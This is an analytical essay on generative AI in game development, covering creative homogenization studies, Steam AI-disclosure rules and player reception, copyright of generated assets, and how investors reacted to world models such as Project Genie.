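*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most detailed experiments on this question. The experiment used eight small tasks, such as writing a very short story around three given words, and collected about 50 answers to each task for each way of working, 4,400 in total. One task was to explain why the stars are disappearing one by one. People working alone suggested that aliens were draining the stars' energy, or that an artist was erasing an illusion. Three AI answers all involved dark matter, in the form of an invisible sheet, a living sheet and a living wave.

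A program measured variety by turning each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaging the differences between pairs of answers. Other people rated how usable and creative the answers were. In a follow-up with GPT-5.4, participants could choose whether to accept the AI's help. The results below include everyone in each group, even those who declined. A score of 1.00 is the result for people working without AI.

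| Help on offer | Share who accepted | Variety | Quality | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finished answer to copy | 50% | 0.84 | 1.24 | 0.60 |
| A draft to edit | 53% | 0.94 | 1.03 | 0.79 |
| Ideas for an answer they wrote themselves | 67% | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Copying raised quality by 24% and cut variety by 16%. Each group had only 50 people, so the differences of about 5% may be due to chance.

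The loss of variety can be hard to notice at first. If a share *x* of people copy the AI's answers, two answers picked at random are both human with probability (1 − x)² and both from the AI with probability x². Total variety is therefore

D(x) = (1 − x)²D_H + x²D_A + 2x(1 − x)D_HA

where D_H is the variety among human answers, D_A the variety among AI answers, and D_HA the average difference between a human answer and an AI one. Suppose D_H and D_HA are both 1. The measured 0.84 at half adoption then implies that D_A is 0.36, so variety falls by 0.64x². If one person in ten copies the AI, the loss is under 1%, but if everyone does, it is 64%. Early users could therefore report better work and see no sign of sameness.

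These results agree with older ones. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes three studies from 2024 in which human-written essays added roughly two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4 essays did. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), people who had seen an AI model's strategies kept producing more similar ideas even after they lost access to it.

But sameness depends partly on how people use the tools. Nguyen and colleagues got more variety in most settings when they used five models and many personas (descriptions of characters for the model to play). *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) used ten personas to generate 300 varied story plots. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), ideas stayed more varied when the AI asked questions than when it made suggestions, although suggestions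 did not reduce variety in a second experiment. A studio could aim for similar variety by giving each district of a city its own model, reference pictures and architect persona.

### What people leave to the model

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examines 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 data-science contests between 2019 and 2026. Many of the programs contain a random seed, the kind of number that selects a *Minecraft* world. The value hardly ever matters to the programmer, and 42 is an old joke from a comic novel. Among programs with a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out to 91.9% by May 2026.

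Variable names and the code for loading data also became more alike. The choice of machine-learning algorithm did not, and by Burtch's main measures the programs' overall approaches stayed as varied as before. Burtch's explanation is that people told the AI which method they wanted and left it the other choices, which converged on defaults. The finding about approaches is less certain than the one about wording, because approaches were slightly more alike in contests with more AI use by one of two measures. Contestants also have a strong reason to differ from their rivals.

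*Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) found a similar split. Programmers who used AI wrote more similar solutions to algorithm problems, even among the correct solutions, but their designs for whole systems were not more similar.

Suppose ten designers each ask an AI for a pawnshop. One wants the owner to be a widow who hates the police, and another wants a former boxer. If none of them mentions the counter, the lighting or the stock, and Burtch's explanation is right, they will get ten different owners in ten very similar shops. A designer can avoid this by specifying more, but that means doing some of the work the AI was supposed to do.

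### From short texts to game worlds

The experiments with stories are a better guide to what happens across many games than within one. Their participants worked without seeing one another's answers, much like unconnected studios. Inside a studio, an art director can see that four streets have the same fountain and reject three of them. A town also needs some sameness, since its houses should look as if the same local builders made them. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) points out that most experiments allow only one way of using AI, such as brainstorming, while people at work go back and forth with it.

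There is some evidence of sameness across games. Madanamootoo and Alla examined fourteen months of records from Gamers Home, an AI service that writes production plans for independent developers. They found several almost identical projects about gardening and trading, created within the same few weeks. They also found that unrelated users had planned the same "3D Time-Manipulation Adventure Game". Users described the generated tasks as good but generic. A themed contest and the service's templates explain part of the similarity, and there are no figures from before AI for comparison. The account is more credible because Madanamootoo co-founded the company and had little reason to publicise the problem.

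Research on level design shows why a generator might lose variety while improving in other ways. *Learning Local Constraints for Reinforcement-Learned Content Generators* (2026) tested small, specially trained generators on *Lode Runner*, an old platform game. The version that made the most playable levels didn't make the most varied ones, and variety fell when the researchers removed rare patterns from the examples. A studio that filters out everything odd to remove faults may also lose its most memorable places.

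Levels can also look different but play the same. *Representing and Generating Levels Over Time through Playtrace Reconstructive Partitioning* (2026) therefore measures differences in solutions as well as in tiles. Its human-made levels differed from one another in 37% of their tiles on average, with no duplicates. An open-world studio could similarly compare the routes testers take through its generated streets, since changing only the colour of the bricks won't change those routes.

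### Why designers want to place things by hand

Kate Compton's bowls of oatmeal were all different but still uninteresting. Many designers would add that exploring is rewarding because someone put things there for a reason. If a wedding ring in the pawnshop has the same initials as a letter in the lighthouse, a player who notices has discovered a small story. Rockstar's art director made a related point about *Grand Theft Auto VI* when he said somebody had thought about every room.

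By this argument, generated objects can make a world worse even if each one is good. Suppose a player can examine 500 objects in a town, and 50 of them lead to something. If the studio adds 4,500 attractive objects that lead nowhere, the share that reward the player falls from one in ten to one in a hundred. The studio's best work is then harder to find, and most players will stop looking.

A language model could also place things for a reason, by writing the town's history, with its marriages and thefts, and leaving traces of each event in the right houses. A co-founder of Yarn Spinner, a tool for writing game dialogue, doubts that the result would be good. On hey.paris, he calls the AI-written stories he has reviewed derivative and says they lack a coherent creative thread. He has read many such stories, but he also sells a tool to writers and doesn't describe a blind comparison. No experiment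 seems to have tested whether players can tell a planned clue from a generated one, or whether they enjoy a clue less once they know it was generated.

Another argument is that designers find ideas by making details. An artist fitting shelves into the pawnshop may find an awkward gap behind the counter, and a level designer may turn it into a hiding place. If the artist had generated the room in one go, they might not have noticed the gap. "Making things is the whole point, so why would you not?" asked Bradley Boothe, one of the makers of *Queen's Domain*, in GamesRadar+'s *It creates lesser games* (July 2026).

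That article draws on interviews with 25 independent developers. For a broader article in June, Wood (2026), *Why so many game developers don't want to use generative AI*, the same reporter interviewed more than 30 people with credits on games such as *Dispatch*, *Dragon Age* and *Marvel Rivals*. The two groups appear to overlap. The independent developers also objected to AI on practical grounds, calling it a threat to their reputations, a legal risk and a trap for beginners.

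Neither group is a representative sample. All 25 independents avoid generative AI, but 36% of respondents to GDC's early 2026 survey used it. If independents used it at that rate, a random sample of 25 would contain no users about 14 times in a million. The interviews are useful for learning what developers object to, but not how many share those objections.

### What designers could gain

For some developers, making every detail by hand gets in the way of design. In Wen's *It might be impossible to develop a game without some amount of AI exposure* (2026), an anonymous independent developer says that working out how to build features took 80% of their time before they used AI for code. Now they can think about why a feature belongs in the game. Trying an idea takes them an afternoon, whereas at a large studio they had to persuade engineers and then wait weeks.

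Faster trials could improve a game a great deal. Suppose one idea in ten is worth keeping. A designer who waits three weeks for each trial can test eight ideas in six months and has a 57% chance of finding at least one good one. Two trials a week would allow about 50 tests and raise the chance to over 99%. This assumes the designer can recognise a good idea after an afternoon, which is easier for a new jump than for a quest that takes twenty hours to finish.

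Small teams can also attempt games they couldn't otherwise afford to make. According to Wen, a solo developer used generative AI tools to make *Slotbound*, which earned more than $1 million in its first week on Steam. That result is exceptional. By Madanamootoo and Alla's figures, only about 300 of the 20,017 games released there in 2025 ever earned that much. *Slotbound* shows that a game made with AI can sell well, but sales don't measure originality, and the game's success is weak evidence that one person could fill an open world.

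A world that changes with the player may be the best reason to use AI, because people can't write one by hand. If a player can burn down any of ten buildings, the town has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states. No writer will produce 1,024 versions of the local gossip, but a language model could write the one that fits, using the engine's record of what has burned. *My firm is more interested in what AI can do* (Collins, 2026) covers someone who led work on *Grand Theft Auto IV* and expects AI to change how games play. Collins isn't fully convinced, and thinks no game has yet established AI the way *Toy Story* established computer animation.

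### Do players enjoy characters that answer freely?

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction*, compared scripted with open-ended dialogue among 130 players of a small game about organising a campus festival. They randomly gave half the players scripted characters and a list of things to say. The other half typed whatever they liked, and a language model answered. Both groups had the same seven tasks, including casual chat, finding a missing key and persuading someone to approve a budget.

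Players with AI characters felt freer, but they had to put in more mental effort, found the game harder to use and trusted it less. Their overall enjoyment wasn't significantly higher. The extra effort was greatest in the most open tasks, such as making friends and creating a poster, where free conversation might seem most useful. Players had to work out what to type and couldn't predict how the character would respond.

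The result is limited evidence about AI characters in general, because the game used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that is now well out of date, and the enjoyment questionnaire was only moderately reliable. The experiment also changed both how players spoke and how characters answered. A game could let players choose from a few suggested lines, which takes little effort, and still generate the replies. *Symbolically Scaffolded Play* (2025) describes another problem, which is that players find AI characters surprising and engaging but quickly notice when the characters contradict themselves. Better models should help with this.

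Commercial games provide only scattered evidence. Players recorded *Fortnite*'s AI-voiced Darth Vader saying racial slurs, according to *generative ai is coming to suck the soul right out*, an article from the online game shop Eneba. The clips show that players tested his limits, but not that they enjoyed talking to him. In *Brave New Wonders*, players direct small machines through an AI command system. Its developers told Creative Bloq, in *Is Brave New Wonders proof there's a place for AI*, that they changed the opening after feedback, introducing the system earlier and making it mandatory so that nobody would miss it. Players may have overlooked the system before the change, or found it and chosen not to use it.

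About 400 released Steam games disclose that they generate content with AI during play, but review scores cover the whole game and can't isolate one feature. Play data would be better. Krafton, for example, could count how many players still choose its optional AI teammate, Ella, after a month. No studio seems to have published such figures. Academic research doesn't fill the gap, since some of the work that *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (2026) reviews involves characters in simulations without human players.

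### When the job is choosing and correcting

Choosing and correcting work was part of world design before generative AI. Compton kept a list of *Spore*'s good planets, and art directors have always sent drawings back. With a generator, a designer might spend most of the day doing this, for example comparing twenty pubs and asking for a lower ceiling in one of them.

Choosing the best of several generated versions improves the result, but only within the generator's range. Suppose a generator makes pubs whose quality is spread evenly between 40 and 60 out of 100. The best of four will average 56, the best of nine 58 and the best of 99 just under 60. At two minutes each, looking at 99 pubs takes more than three hours, and none will score 70. To get a pub that good, the designer has to change the instructions or the model, or rebuild part of the pub by hand.

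The designer also has to choose the 20 pubs as a set. If an open fireplace always makes a pub look better, picking the best pub for each street will produce 20 pubs with fireplaces. A slightly worse pub with a boat hanging from its ceiling may improve the town more than another pub with a fireplace.

Choosing well takes experience. Madanamootoo and Alla report that new students on a training programme with 900 members can produce a professional-looking plan on their first day, but can't reliably tell a good plan from a plausible one. This is the company's impression rather than a measurement. If it is right, studios will need people who have built enough game content to recognise flaws in what AI generates, while giving beginners fewer chances to gain that experience.

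Executives often promise that people will supply the ideas and AI will produce the content. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the results were more alike when people supplied ideas and the AI wrote the final text than when the AI supplied ideas and people did the writing. But the more varied method saved less time. In the follow-up, groups offered ideas took 12% less time than people without AI, while groups offered finished answers took 40% less.

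The detective game *The Roottrees Are Dead* originally used pictures from the image generator Midjourney. For the Steam version, an artist replaced them with new art, using the generated pictures as a reference. The developers had already tested the game with those pictures, so they knew which ones it needed before the artist drew them.

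## How do players, shops and copyright law treat generated content?

A studio that sells a game on Steam, the largest shop for PC games, has to tell customers if the finished game contains generated pictures. Many players say they dislike such content, but it is much less clear how many refuse to buy games that contain it. The studio also may not hold the copyright to everything in its game world, because American copyright covers only what people contributed.

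### What Steam requires

Valve, which runs Steam, has required developers to disclose their use of generative AI since January 2024. Developers fill in a form before release, and Steam shows much of what they disclose on the game's store page. Valve's *Content Survey* separates content that AI made during development from content it makes while the game runs. For the second kind, developers must also describe the guardrails that stop the AI from generating illegal content. Valve doesn't accept games that generate adult-only sexual content live.

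The original rule listed code alongside art and sound. In January 2026 Valve rewrote it to clarify that tools such as code helpers need no disclosure, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules*. Developers must still disclose generated content in the game, on its store page or in its marketing. The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026) lists artwork, sound, narrative and translation as Valve's current examples of such content.

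For the pawnshop, the studio would have to declare a generated guitar in the window or a machine translation of the owner's lines. It wouldn't have to declare an alarm script written with a coding assistant, or a generated sketch that an artist later replaced. The rule is less clear about a game whose code comes almost entirely from an AI agent, since players experience what the code does but never see the code itself.

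Some developers disclose more than they have to. Crystal Dynamics put an AI disclosure on its *Tomb Raider* remake but said that people had made all the finished content. *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* points out that the game shouldn't have needed a disclosure if that is true. A label therefore doesn't guarantee that players will see any generated content.

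Valve's staff compare the form with the game before release. In November, Kerr (2026) reported in *Valve says Steam reviews are taking 12 business days* that a surge in submissions had lengthened this review to as long as 12 business days. Reviewers cannot reliably recognise a generated texture by looking at it, so the rule still depends mostly on developers' honesty.

### Other shops and awards

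The Epic Games Store had no comparable label in November 2025, according to The Dispute Index. Epic's chief executive, Tim Sweeney, argues that labels make no sense because nearly every future game will involve AI. Koselke (2026), in *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"*, quotes him comparing the label to a "Scarlet Letter". Epic competes with Steam, so Sweeney isn't a neutral critic. The developer Mike Bithell and the composer Joris de Man have defended the labels, arguing that customers should know what they are buying.

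Since November 2024, Itch.io, a shop for independent games, has required people who sell game assets to declare their use of generative AI. Google Play requires apps that generate content live to give users a way to report offensive results. Steam has a similar reporting button for illegal content, according to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*.

Award organizers differ even more. In December 2025 *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* won game of the year at The Game Awards, the industry's best-known ceremony. The smaller Indie Game Awards, which bar games made with generative AI, gave it two prizes that month and then took them back. Its studio had used generated placeholder textures, and some stayed in the game until a patch removed them days after release.

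### What players tell surveys

GameDiscoverCo, a newsletter about the games business, asked about 3,800 Steam players in mid-2026 about AI content in games. According to 3DM's Chinese report on the survey, *调查称玩家对游戏AI内容矛盾！90％会看有没有 70％会接受* (2026), 23.4% of respondents were completely fine with AI content, 19.6% found it acceptable, 25.6% were neutral and 23.3% didn't much like it. Only 8.1% said they would not consider playing a game with AI content under any circumstances.

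PlayGround.ru's *68,6% пользователей Steam не против ИИ в играх* reports that 68.6% of Steam users don't mind AI in games, a figure that combines the 43% who approved with those who were neutral. Generated art, voices and stories were the most disputed uses. 44.4% said they looked at Steam's AI label carefully, 44.7% glanced at it and 10.9% ignored it.

Players were far more hostile in an earlier survey. In late 2025 the research company Quantic Foundry asked 1,799 players about their attitude to generative AI in games, and 85% were negative. About 63% chose the most negative answer. Neither sample represents all players. GameDiscoverCo described its respondents as more dedicated than average, and Quantic Foundry drew on people who had taken its online quiz about why they play. The two surveys also asked different questions, and someone can hate generated art and still buy a game that contains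 some.

### Do labelled games get worse reviews?

*Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026) analysed 508,192 English-language Steam reviews to compare games that disclose their use of generative AI with games that players had tagged as procedurally generated.

| Reviews compared | Recommended, AI label | Recommended, procedural tag | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
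| All | 68.4% | 86.3% | 17.9 |
| Paid games | 78.9% | 86.9% | 8.0 |
| Free games | 50.1% | 83.1% | 33.0 |
| Unfinished games on early sale | 77.8% | 85.8% | 8.0 |
| Full releases | 65.7% | 86.8% | 21.1 |
| Reviewers with at least two hours of play | 79.5% | 91.0% | 11.5 |

The gap is far smaller among paid games, which matter most to a studio planning an open world. It also varies by genre, from 27.5 points for action games to 1.6 for simulations. After adjusting for price, early sale and playing time, Bazzaz and Cooper still found that the AI label multiplied the odds of a recommendation by 0.63. If 87% of reviewers would otherwise recommend a game, that lowers the share to about 81%.

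The comparison is biased against the AI games. Players apply the procedural tag, so only games with players get it, while developers apply the AI label even to games that nobody buys. Procedural games also cost more on average, at $14.70 against $10.23.

Open protest against AI explains very little of the gap. Only 4.7% of the reviews of AI games mentioned AI, and about half of those recommended the game anyway. Removing every review that mentioned AI would raise the recommendation rate only from 68.4% to about 69.3%. Most unhappy reviewers complained about something else, though AI may have caused those faults without the reviewers knowing it.

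To learn what the protesters objected to, Bazzaz and Cooper sampled 600 reviews that mentioned AI. The most common complaint was that generated content seemed careless, with extra fingers or robotic voices, and some reviewers then doubted the parts that people had made. Others enjoyed a game but voted against it to protect artists' jobs. A few complained that a developer *hadn't* used AI to fix a bad translation.

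Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026), in *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, searched negative reviews for words linked to criticism of AI. The rate was 22.3% for games labelled as using AI and 17.2% for unlabelled games. The comparison included only 19 unlabelled games, so the difference could be due to chance. The list also included words such as "lazy" and "soulless", which players used to describe bad games long before generative AI.

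### Do they sell less?

Paid Steam games with an AI label received about 53% fewer reviews in their first month than games without one, after adjusting for publisher, developer experience and type of game. The figure comes from Burton's (2025) analysis in *AI in Games* of 9,879 games released between January and October 2025, as reported in PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam*. Analysts use review counts as a proxy for sales, which Steam doesn't publish. The gap was largest for experienced developers and absent for low-quality games.

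fragwyz, in *Three years of AI on Steam*, counted all 53,597 games released there over three years. Labelled games reached 100 reviews, or roughly 3,000 sales, at about 55% of the rate of unlabelled games released in the same month. That ratio hadn't improved in two years.

Neither result shows that the label drives buyers away, because cheap games may both use AI more often and get fewer reviews. For example, a shop might sell 1,000 well-funded games that average 200 reviews each and 1,000 cheap ones that average 50. If 10% of the well-funded games and 40% of the cheap ones use AI, the AI games average 80 reviews, 43% fewer than the average of 140 for the others, even if the label has no effect.

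Burton's adjustments remove part of this problem, but an experienced developer can still have a small budget. According to the report, a hidden factor could account for the result only if it nearly tripled the odds of using AI and cut reviews by 22%. The 22% looks too low, because a factor that cuts reviews by that much can't produce a gap of 53%, even if every AI game has it and no other game does. But a small art and marketing budget could easily cut a game's reviews by more than half.

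The player survey is another reason to doubt that the label causes the whole 53% drop. If every respondent who disliked AI content decided not to buy, sales would fall by 31%. The loss could grow if weak early sales led Steam to promote a game less, but some of the drop is probably because the labelled games were weaker.

fragwyz found that 22% of the higher-earning AI games added their AI label after release, often around the January 2026 rule change, so earlier buyers can't have been reacting to it. These games could provide a better test of the label's effect if someone compared their sales just before and after it appeared with those of similar games over the same weeks.

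An earlier experiment by Bazzaz and Cooper, which they summarise in the new paper, controlled for differences in quality. Players tried short levels of *Super Mario Bros.* and the puzzle game *Sokoban* without being told whether a person or AI had made them. They guessed barely better than chance, yet rated the levels they believed to be AI-made as less fun. They may have been prejudiced against AI, or they may have assumed that levels they disliked were AI-made.

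### Three disputed releases

*Crimson Desert*, an open-world game from the Korean studio Pearl Abyss, came out in March 2026 with generated placeholder art still in it. Players found the art and complained. The studio apologised and promised to replace it, according to Parrish (2026) in *Here Are The Opening Night Live Games You Can Ignore*. PC Gamer reports that the game still sold millions of copies, though nobody knows how many it would have sold without the dispute.

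*Clair Obscur* had sold five million copies by October 2025, two months before the Indie Game Awards withdrew its prizes, so that figure doesn't reflect any sales lost to the publicity.

*Call of Duty: Black Ops 6* is a stronger example, because its publisher kept using generated art after players objected. In December 2024, players noticed a zombie Santa Claus who seemed to have six fingers on one hand. Activision later stated on Steam that it used generative AI for some assets. *Steam games that openly use generative AI earned $660 million this year*, a GamesRadar+ article about an estimate for 2025, includes the game. However, a famous series can survive complaints that might ruin an unknown game, and fragwyz found that the two best-selling AI games often brought in more than half of the quarterly revenue from all AI games.

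Hiding AI use may be riskier than admitting it. Parrish mentions several developers, including the makers of *The Alters*, who disclosed their AI use only after players caught them. Bazzaz and Cooper cite experiments outside games in which people trusted someone less for admitting to AI use, and even less when a third party exposed it.

### What a studio owns in the United States

American copyright requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. The US Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that, with current systems, writing prompts doesn't make someone the author of the output, however long the prompts are, because the user doesn't control how the model carries them out. A person can still claim copyright in their own work where it remains recognisable in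 the output, in a creative selection or arrangement of generated pieces, and in creative changes made afterwards.

The Office had already applied this reasoning to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic illustrated with Midjourney. In 2023 it protected the text and the arrangement of the pages but not the individual pictures. In 2025 it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image whose maker repeatedly selected areas for a model to fill in. That registration covers how the maker chose and combined the parts.

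Suppose artists have edited the generated fishing town. A studio's likely position in the United States would be:

| Part of the town | What people did | What the studio can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Crates and roofs | Wrote prompts and picked the best results | Nothing in the individual objects |
| Lighthouse | Drew it, then had a model turn the drawing into 3D | Whatever remains recognisable from the drawing |
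| Church | Redesigned the tower of a generated church | The new tower |
| Harbour front | Chose and placed each building by hand | The arrangement, but not the generated buildings |
| Back streets | Let a program place houses according to rules | Uncertain, probably little |
| Quests and dialogue | Wrote them | All of the text |

Copyright covers edits to generated content only if they are creative. An artist who rearranges a mesh so that a door opens probably hasn't added anything that copyright covers. When the studio registers the game's copyright, it has to exclude generated parts that are more than trivial. It should also keep drawings and earlier versions, because in a lawsuit it may have to show which parts people made.

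Someone who pirates the whole game still infringes copyright, because they also copy its dialogue and other human work. Copyright protects the studio less against a rival who takes only generated assets, such as crates and roofs. This matters little for a crate, which any studio can generate, but it matters a great deal for a generated hero whose face the studio wants to sell on T-shirts. Trademark law can protect the hero's name and sometimes their appearance, but only as a sign of who made the product.

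### Europe, Japan and China

The European Union also requires a human author, who must have made free and creative choices. In 2023 a Prague court refused to protect an image from the generator DALL·E. British law is unusual in giving 50 years of protection to computer-generated works with no human author, though the government has consulted on abolishing this.

Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs looks at how much a person contributed, including how detailed their instructions were and whether they kept revising them in response to the results. In November 2025, police in Chiba referred a man to prosecutors for copying an AI image whose maker reported using more than 20,000 prompts.

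Chinese courts have been the most willing to grant copyright in generated work. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court protected a picture made with Stable Diffusion because the user had chosen and adjusted the prompts and settings. Later courts have asked for more evidence of creative work, and in 2025 one refused to protect generated pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair. A studio could therefore own the copyright in a generated character in China but not in the United States.

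### Lawsuits over training data

Owning an asset doesn't protect a studio if the asset infringes someone else's rights. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. They object to Midjourney training on their films and to its output showing characters such as Darth Vader and Batman. Midjourney argues that its training is fair use, the American exception for certain unlicensed copying. As of early 2026, these cases had not reached trial, and a 2023 suit by a group of artists against Stability AI, Midjourney and others was due for trial in April 2027.

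Two rulings from June 2025, both about books, suggest how American courts may treat game art. In a case against Anthropic, one judge found that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, and the judge gave preliminary approval in September 2025. In the other case, a different judge ruled for Meta but warned that training could be unlawful if the output flooded the market for the originals. Artists who sell 3D models could use that argument, since a generator trained on their work competes with them directly.

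European courts have disagreed about whether an AI model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled that Stable Diffusion doesn't store the photographs it learned from, and so largely rejected Getty Images' case against Stability AI. Getty had already dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. It later got permission to appeal. A week after the London ruling, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain song lyrics they had memorised. OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering its next steps.

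A studio may be liable for selling a game with a generated character that looks like Batman, even if its AI supplier wins the lawsuits over training. Developers on Steam also promise Valve that their games contain nothing infringing, so an artist has to check generated content for resemblance to existing characters as well as for errors such as broken doors.

### When the savings disappear

Suppose AI saves a studio an amount *S*, the game would otherwise take in *R*, and the studio keeps a share *k* after the shop's commission. The saving disappears once the studio loses this fraction of its sales:

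q = S / (kR)

In the earlier example, halving the cost of assets saved 15% of a $200 million budget, or $30 million. If the game would have taken in $400 million and the studio keeps 70%, that saving covers a loss of up to 10.7% of sales. If only the 8.1% who reject all AI content stay away, the studio loses $22.7 million and is $7.3 million ahead. But if it also pays artists $10 million to remake the main characters and landmarks so that it owns them, it is $2.7 million worse off.

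A studio that uses AI for only a few textures may save $1 million and still lose the same buyers, so visible AI content is worth using only if the savings are large. Using AI for coding and testing is safer, because Steam doesn't require a label for it and players see no generated pictures to object to. Copyright in AI-written code is as weak as in AI-generated art, but a studio can keep its source code secret, while anyone who buys the game can see the art.

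## Do cheaper worlds weaken the large studios?

On 30 January 2026, the day after Google released Project Genie to the public, Unity's shares closed down about 24%, Roblox's about 13% and Take-Two's about 8%. Genie's worlds lasted only 60 seconds, so they were no substitute for *Grand Theft Auto VI*. Investors seem to have feared that a later product would let thousands of small teams build worlds that only a few large studios can afford today. Joost van Dreunen, who teaches the business of games at New York University and runs a data company, thought the sell-off came far too soon, as he wrote in *Engine Failure*.

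### What investors had to believe

A company's shares are worth the profits investors expect it to make, with distant profits counting for less than near ones. Take-Two's shares could therefore fall 8% even if investors thought the company would probably survive. If a risk has probability *p* and would destroy a fraction *L* of a company's value, the share price should fall by *p* × *L*. An 8% chance of ruin would justify Take-Two's fall, and so would a 16% chance of losing half its value. For Unity, the equivalent figures are 24% and 48%.

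Most of a company's value also lies in the distant future. Suppose profits grow by 4% a year and investors discount them by 9% a year. The fraction of the value that comes from profits more than *T* years away is

(1.04 / 1.09)^T

or 79% for five years. If world models do no harm for five years, Take-Two's fall implies profits about 10% lower in every later year. Unity's implies profits about 30% lower.

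These beliefs are bold but not absurd, so the crudeness of Genie's worlds is a weak objection to them. The analyst Piotr Poniatowski made that objection in Sherwood News' *Video game experts say Google’s Project Genie isn’t an industry killer* (2026), calling the app a "one-minute-long walking simulator generator". In the same article, Andrew Marok of the investment bank Raymond James made the better objection that investors had jumped from models that can generate environments to the conclusion that engines are obsolete. A commercial game has to follow the same rules every time and run for a huge audience, and Genie did neither.

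Some of the selling is still hard to explain. Google had announced the underlying model, Genie 3, the previous August, so the technology was not new. Van Dreunen also points to AppLovin, which sells the advertising that brings players to mobile games. Its shares fell by 17%, although a large increase in new games should raise demand for advertising.

### What the shares did next

The three companies' shares have since moved in different directions. The January prices in this table come from van Dreunen, and the later ones from FinancialContent's *Unity (U) stock trades up, here is why* (2026), InTickers' *Roblox Corporation (RBLX) Stock Analysis*, and Phillips's *Take-Two Stock Just Sank Almost 4% on the Day GTA VI Launched* (2026).

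| Company | Fall on 30 January | Price after the fall | Later price | Change since 30 January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unity | 24% | $29.35 | $51.02 (6 November) | +74% |
| Roblox | 13% | $66.24 | $43.38 (about 2 November) | −35% |
| Take-Two | 8% | $220.80 | $208.65 (19 November) | −6% |

Unity fell furthest in January and has done best since, but mostly for reasons unrelated to its engine. Mobilegamer.biz's *Unity posts first profit since its IPO as Vector grows 126%* (2026) reports that advertising revenue rose by 44% in the third quarter, to $457 million, nearly three quarters of the company's total. Revenue from the division that includes the engine rose by 8%, to $165 million. AppLovin's revenue rose by 55% in the same quarter, to a record $2.2 billion, so investors who sold in January seem to have been wrong about advertising.

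Roblox shares fell another 19% in after-hours trading in October, when the company published its quarterly results. Mobilegamer.biz's *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls* (2026) attributes the drop to two causes, neither of which involves a world model: the hits that drove the platform's growth in 2025 had faded, and new safety measures had reduced how much people played.

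Take-Two's share price mostly followed news about *Grand Theft Auto VI*. It rose 6.2% on 18 November, when the reviews appeared, and fell 3.7% the next day, when the game went on sale. The market dropped about 2% that day, and hedge funds had bet on a fall after the release. After four months of losses, the shares gained 19% in November, their best month since 2017, according to El Español's *Los récords del GTA VI llegan a Wall Street* (2026).

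Google launched the stronger Genie 4 in late October, and Unity's shares reached their highest price in a year soon afterwards. Investors apparently no longer see each new world model as an urgent threat. They could still be wrong, since those who sold in January were betting on what would happen over many years.

### The case that large studios lose

According to the pessimistic argument, few companies can afford to make an open world, so those few face little competition. If AI makes worlds cheap, the argument continues, many more studios will enter the market, and players will have so many good worlds to choose from that prices and profits will fall.

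The cost of development keeps rivals out today. *Videogame stocks slide on Google's AI model* (Kachwala, 2026) reports that some premium games take five to seven years and hundreds of millions of dollars to make. A newcomer also needs enough money to survive its failures. If one game in four succeeds, a company has to make eight to have a 90% chance of at least one success. At $200 million each, those eight games cost $1.6 billion.

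AI hasn't come close to removing that cost. Halving the cost of assets might save 15% of a budget, which would bring the eight games down to $1.36 billion. In early 2026, the consultancy Naavik estimated that each of AI's many small uses raises productivity by 10–15%. If that applied to all the work on a game, it would cut the cost by 9–13%. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so the estimate is probably too low for programming. A tenfold drop in the cost of making games would remove the barrier, because all eight would then cost $160 million, less than one does now.

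Large studios can buy the same tools, however. Whether cheaper production helps newcomers catch up depends on how much players value ever larger and denser worlds. Suppose a game's appeal, on a scale from zero to one, is

A = kB / (kB + 20)

where *B* is the budget in millions of dollars and *k* is how many times cheaper AI makes the work. Each extra million adds less appeal than the last.

| Production becomes | Appeal of a $200 million game | Appeal of a $20 million game | Gap |
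|---|---|---|---|
| No cheaper | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Twice as cheap | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Ten times as cheap | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.08 |

The small studio nearly catches up in this example because players have almost all the world they want. If players valued every doubling of content equally, the gap would never close. The history of *No Man's Sky* suggests that people tire quickly of extra land. Nobody has measured how quickly they tire of extra detail, which is what Rockstar spends its money on.

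### More games, but few that earn much

Many more developers are releasing games. Steam received about 14,000 games in 2023, 19,000 in 2024 and between 20,000 and 21,000 in 2025, depending on the source. In the first eleven months of 2026, it received 29,554. The jump from 2023 to 2024 came before AI agents could write a game, so AI can't explain all of the growth. It probably explains much of the growth in 2026, because most of the additional games disclose AI use.

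Very few of these games threaten a large publisher. About 300 games from 2025, or 1.5% of that year's releases, earned more than $1 million, and $1 million is 0.5% of a $200 million budget. If about 300 of this year's releases also earn that much, the share will drop to about 1%.

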